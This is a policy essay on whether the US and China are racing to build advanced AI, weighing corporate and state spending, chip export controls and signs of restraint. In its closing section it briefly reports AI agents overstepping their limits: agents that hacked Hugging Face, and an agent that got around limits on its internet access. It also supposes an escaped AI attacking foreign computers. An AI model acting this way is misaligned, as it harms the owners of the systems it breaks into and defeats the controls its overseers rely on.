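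### What the companies give up

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion that year, much of it in data centres. In January they had expected to invest about $640 billion.

This spending takes nearly all the cash the companies earn. In the first nine months of 2026 they invested $497 billion, while their operations brought in $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a report on the Turkish site Hisse.net. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares, after buying back more than $66 billion worth in the same months of 2025. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its October results, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). They fell partly because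 its search business grew slowly and partly because investors disliked the spending, which Alphabet expects to increase significantly in 2027.

The companies' AI spending may have little to do with beating China. Fitzgerald counts how often companies mention superintelligence when they discuss their results, and found no mentions from Amazon or Google. Amazon talked about growth in its cloud business, and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. These companies would probably compete with each other almost as hard if China had no AI industry. If customers stopped paying, the companies might cut their spending sharply, however worried the US government was about China.

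Large Chinese cloud companies used to invest a much smaller share of their revenue than their American counterparts. In the third quarter of 2025, they invested 10 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the American companies, according to UBS figures in Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. By the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 25 and 33 per cent, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies on the Chinese financial site JRJ. The two banks may have counted different companies, but the Chinese increase is too large for that to explain all of it.

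In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent invested 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than in all of 2025. This was about 40 per cent of its revenue, roughly the same share as Google's, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Alibaba invested about 19 per cent of its revenue. Both Chinese companies spent more cash than they earned.

A Chinese company that commits the same share as Google still has much less to spend, and it can't easily borrow or raise the rest. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and $285.9 billion into American AI. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright of the research firm Rhodium Group thinks a shortage of money will probably hold China back more than a shortage of chips in the long run. If so, even very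 determined Chinese companies will struggle to match American effort.

### How large is the difference?

Estimates of China's total AI spending depend on what they include. Rhodium Group expects Chinese capital spending on AI to double to $139 billion in 2026 (*Examining China's AI Financing*). The credit-rating agency Moody's compared large technology companies in China and the US (Caixin Global, 2026). A research team linked to the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, argued that such comparisons exaggerate the gap. The team also counted the cost of training and running models (The Korea Times, *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*, 2026).

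| Estimate for 2026 | United States | China | Chinese spending as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank in The Korea Times, large technology companies' capital spending | Not given | Not given | About 12% |
| Rhodium Group, AI capital spending | Not given | $139 billion | 15–20% |
| Moody's, in Caixin Global | More than $785 billion | $140–165 billion | About 18–21% |
| Think tank in The Korea Times, all AI spending | $840 billion | $220 billion | About 26% |

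China's economy is also smaller, at roughly $21 trillion compared with $32 trillion for the United States. Even on the last estimate, the most favourable to China, Chinese AI spending is about 1 per cent of the country's economy, while American spending is about 2.6 per cent.

These figures may understate China's effort. Stan says that Rhodium surveyed 13 listed companies, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, isn't listed. The company had already raised its 2026 investment plans by at least a quarter in May, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). Land and construction are cheaper in China, so a dollar buys more data centre there, though not more imported chips. The American companies also build some data centres abroad, so not all their spending adds to American capacity.

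### What the governments give up

The American government leaves most of the spending to companies. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That was only about 0.2 per cent of the defence budget, though it has probably grown since. By comparison, NASA received 4.4 per cent of all federal spending at its peak.

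Washington has given up some American companies' sales by restricting exports of advanced chips since 2022. On 16 November 2026 it also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But it still lets China buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, with a licence, which suggests that officials don't think everything is at stake.

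It also accepts more risk from AI than many people in the industry would like. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he would not allow "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This could be a sign of resolve, but he also called AI "almost completely good", and refusing to regulate it takes less resolve if he sees little danger in it.

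The Chinese government puts in more of its own money, though nobody outside it knows how much. State-guided investment funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to the Greek news site Enikos's summary of a New York Times article. That averages less than $8 billion a year, although most of the money probably came in later years. In 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more, but that money may take years to produce data centres, and some promises may count the same money twice. The government's 2025 budget set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology, a category far broader than AI. That was about 8 per cent more than in 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*.

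Total investment in China fell in the first seven months of 2026, but investment in chips and information services rose sharply, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's research institute. This is better evidence of China's priorities because money was tight. Companies did much of this investing, though, so it doesn't measure the government's resolve alone. Official enthusiasm also has limits. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that a Communist Party publication warned against building data centres without enough demand for them.

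Electricity is one of China's main advantages, and in August its planning agency discussed developing computing and power systems together. Yet American data centres had 52 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, compared with 28 in China. The International Energy Agency, as cited in Caixin Global, expects these figures to reach 100 and 67 gigawatts by 2030. China's capacity would rise from just over half of America's to two-thirds, but the gap would grow from 24 gigawatts to 33. China's power stations also serve factories, homes and electric cars, so building them quickly is weak evidence of how much China wants to lead in AI.

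### Does China want to build AGI?

In November 2024, Gwern argued that there was no AI race because China wasn't racing (reproduced in Larks, 2024, *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*). He was summarising Steve Hsu, an American physicist who had just visited China and described a "quiet confidence" there, which Gwern took to mean something close to apathy. On this view, Americans could spend fortunes inventing AGI, and China would copy it a few years later, produce it more cheaply and make most of the money. Gwern saw no Chinese Manhattan Project and no official willing to risk his career by asking for one.

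A reader posted the transcript of Hsu's remarks, which differs from Gwern's version. In it, Hsu describes national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and supply the power. The people he met thought China might not fully catch up for some years but would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. Hsu then corrected Gwern himself, saying that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, and that Chinese scientists do pursue obvious breakthroughs in a coordinated way. He added that careerist groups in science, which he had called a mafia, exist in the West too. But he agreed that few top Chinese officials are visionaries about AGI, whether hopeful or fearful.

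Both men thought China was confident, but Gwern thought it was waiting and Hsu thought it was working. Gwern set out his view at greater length the same month in *The State of Chinese AI* (Gwern, 2024). He thought China probably had hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, but scattered in small groups that couldn't train a frontier model together. In his view, Chinese companies copied whatever Americans had just done because copying was safe. He asked of the much larger training runs to come, "Where is the will at Baidu or Alibaba or Tencent for that?" He called this an extreme case that he didn't necessarily believe too strongly, and noted that he knew no Mandarin.

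He also said how readers could check it. They should ask after six months where the latest result everyone was rushing to copy had come from, after 12 whether the best AI data centre was in China, and after 18 whether they used a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was clearly better than any Western one. The answers to the second and third questions supported him. The first is less clear, because DeepSeek released R1 only two months after he wrote. R1 followed OpenAI's o1, as he would have predicted, but American companies then studied R1.

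The answer to his question about will has changed, since Tencent is now investing as large a share of its revenue as Google is. But the companies' ambitions vary. Sinolytics' *Whitepaper AI* says that several leading Chinese AI companies have declared AGI their goal, while The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* says that this ambition is rare in China and names Alibaba and DeepSeek as companies that have it. Some of the investment may have little to do with AGI, because Tencent and Alibaba can also use AI to sell advertisements and recommend products.

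There is little public evidence that China's government is racing to AGI. Transformer points out that the AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which it would have to do to train the largest possible model. Xi Jinping did tell researchers and business people in February that China should use its ability to concentrate resources on major projects, according to Enikos, but the projects he favours put AI into factories, hospitals and schools, partly because China's population is ageing.

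A secret programme is possible, but it would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them. On present evidence, Hsu seems closer to the truth than Gwern. China is making a large and growing effort to stay near the frontier, but it has not committed to reaching AGI first. That could change quickly, and companies that have spent several years building data centres would give China a much better start than it had in 2024.

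### Can one side's racing make the other race?

In a security dilemma, each side's precautions alarm the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that this is most dangerous when attack is easier than defence, so nobody can safely wait, and preparations for the two look the same.

AI meets the second condition unusually well. The same data centre can design medicines or look for flaws in another country's software, and satellite images don't show which it is doing. Whether AI meets the first condition depends on how much a short lead is worth. But governments that overestimate the value of a short lead may be just as afraid as they would be if it were really that valuable.

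A worried government's best response depends on why its rival is trying so hard. If China is driven mostly by fear of the United States, American restraint might lead it to slow down. If China would try just as hard anyway, restraint would mainly help it catch up.

Chinese ambition seems to have raised American resolve. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to lift rules that Chinese companies didn't face. Trump had already made the decision, so R1 helped justify it but didn't cause it.

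American pressure may have strengthened Chinese resolve too. Hsu said that export controls had helped Chinese chip companies. When the United States and its allies threatened to cut off supplies, he said, companies that might otherwise have bought foreign products had to work together on Chinese ones.

The counter-argument is that China was already trying to build up its chip industry before the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips in 2022. It set up a national investment fund in 2014, which raised about 139 billion yuan, followed by about 204 billion in a second round in 2019 and 344 billion in a third in 2024. Because the economy also grew, each round equalled between 0.2 and 0.26 per cent of China's output that year. So although the 2024 increase looks like a response to the controls, the government's commitment by this measure rose only slightly after 2022. The fund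 is just one of many ways it supports chipmakers, however, and the second round may itself have been partly a response to American restrictions, since the United States had already cut off the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei from important suppliers.

Chinese companies' behaviour changed more clearly. Goldman Sachs says they used to spend 50 to 75 per cent of their capital budgets on foreign chips and are now shifting towards domestic ones. The government had wanted this for years, but companies had good reason to prefer Nvidia's chips, which were better. American export controls made Nvidia an unreliable supplier, which gave the companies a commercial reason to switch.

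The restrictions of November 2026 are an unusually direct test because companies responded within weeks. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips and was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia hardware budget.

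China has also passed up chips it could have bought. On 20 November, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought they were "probably many years behind". Bessent had an interest in making the policy look successful, and the companies may have feared that Washington would reverse it. Still, accepting worse AI for several years to be independent later is a real sacrifice, and good evidence that China wants its own chip industry, perhaps more than it wants the best model in 2027.

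More effort didn't immediately produce more progress. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model and that Moonshot AI warned its main releases might come more than a year apart instead of every six months. Chinese chip designers also can't easily get more chips made, because SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, has trouble expanding and TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders.

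So the controls seem to increase China's resolve while reducing how much it achieves with the same effort. The delay to Chinese models matters most in a short race, but Ding warned that a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry could matter more in a long one.

### Who promoted the idea of a race?

Transformer accuses American technology companies of promoting the race for their own benefit. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, opponents with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill, which would have required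 safety tests, would let China take the lead.

Others had money at stake more directly. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon contract, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. It isn't clear what he was counting, but 2026 estimates of total spending are closer to the reverse. Shortly after publishing his warning about China, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invested in energy, chips and data centres and grew to more than $1.5 billion.

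OpenAI says the choice is between AI built on democratic principles and AI built by an authoritarian state. Amodei has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. These fears don't depend on China already racing to AGI, because a country months behind might take the lead for other reasons. Aschenbrenner may also have invested in data centres because he believed what he wrote. Transformer itself accepts that some advocates of the race are sincere.

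The companies also disagree about policy. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic wants to withhold them. Each position suits the company's business, which is a reason to check their claims independently, but that doesn't mean the rivalry is imaginary. The Chinese government has its own reasons for wanting to depend less on American suppliers.

Calling AI development a race may also do harm by making it one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. One remark is not much evidence, but it describes how a security dilemma works inside a government, where the people who want restraint lose the argument because of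 what the other side has said.

### Signs of restraint

In 2026, some companies gave up progress for safety. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model it had planned to release in October. These decisions show that OpenAI doesn't put winning above everything, but they followed failures it could hardly ignore.

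Amodei went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. But Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, which makes his plan easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing. The American plan for controlling nuclear weapons in 1946 would similarly have required the Soviet Union to stop while it was behind.

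These appeals had little visible effect on investment. In July the four large American companies expected to spend $720 billion to $745 billion during the year, and in October they expected $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft had reduced its figure by $5 billion because suppliers were late. Fitzgerald thought their combined spending would probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry seriously slowed down.

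In late September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version said "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

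In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent, who stressed that this had "nothing to do with competition". Both sides give up little by promising this, because neither country's military leadership is eager to let AI take command and neither country can inspect the other's software. The meeting came three days after the new American chip restrictions and two days after Beijing threatened to retaliate if Washington went ahead with them.

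Bessent had described the dialogue's purpose more modestly on 10 November, saying it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Preventing misunderstandings could still help in a security dilemma. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But the two governments haven't settled what they would report or how, and neither would learn from an incident channel how hard the other was racing.
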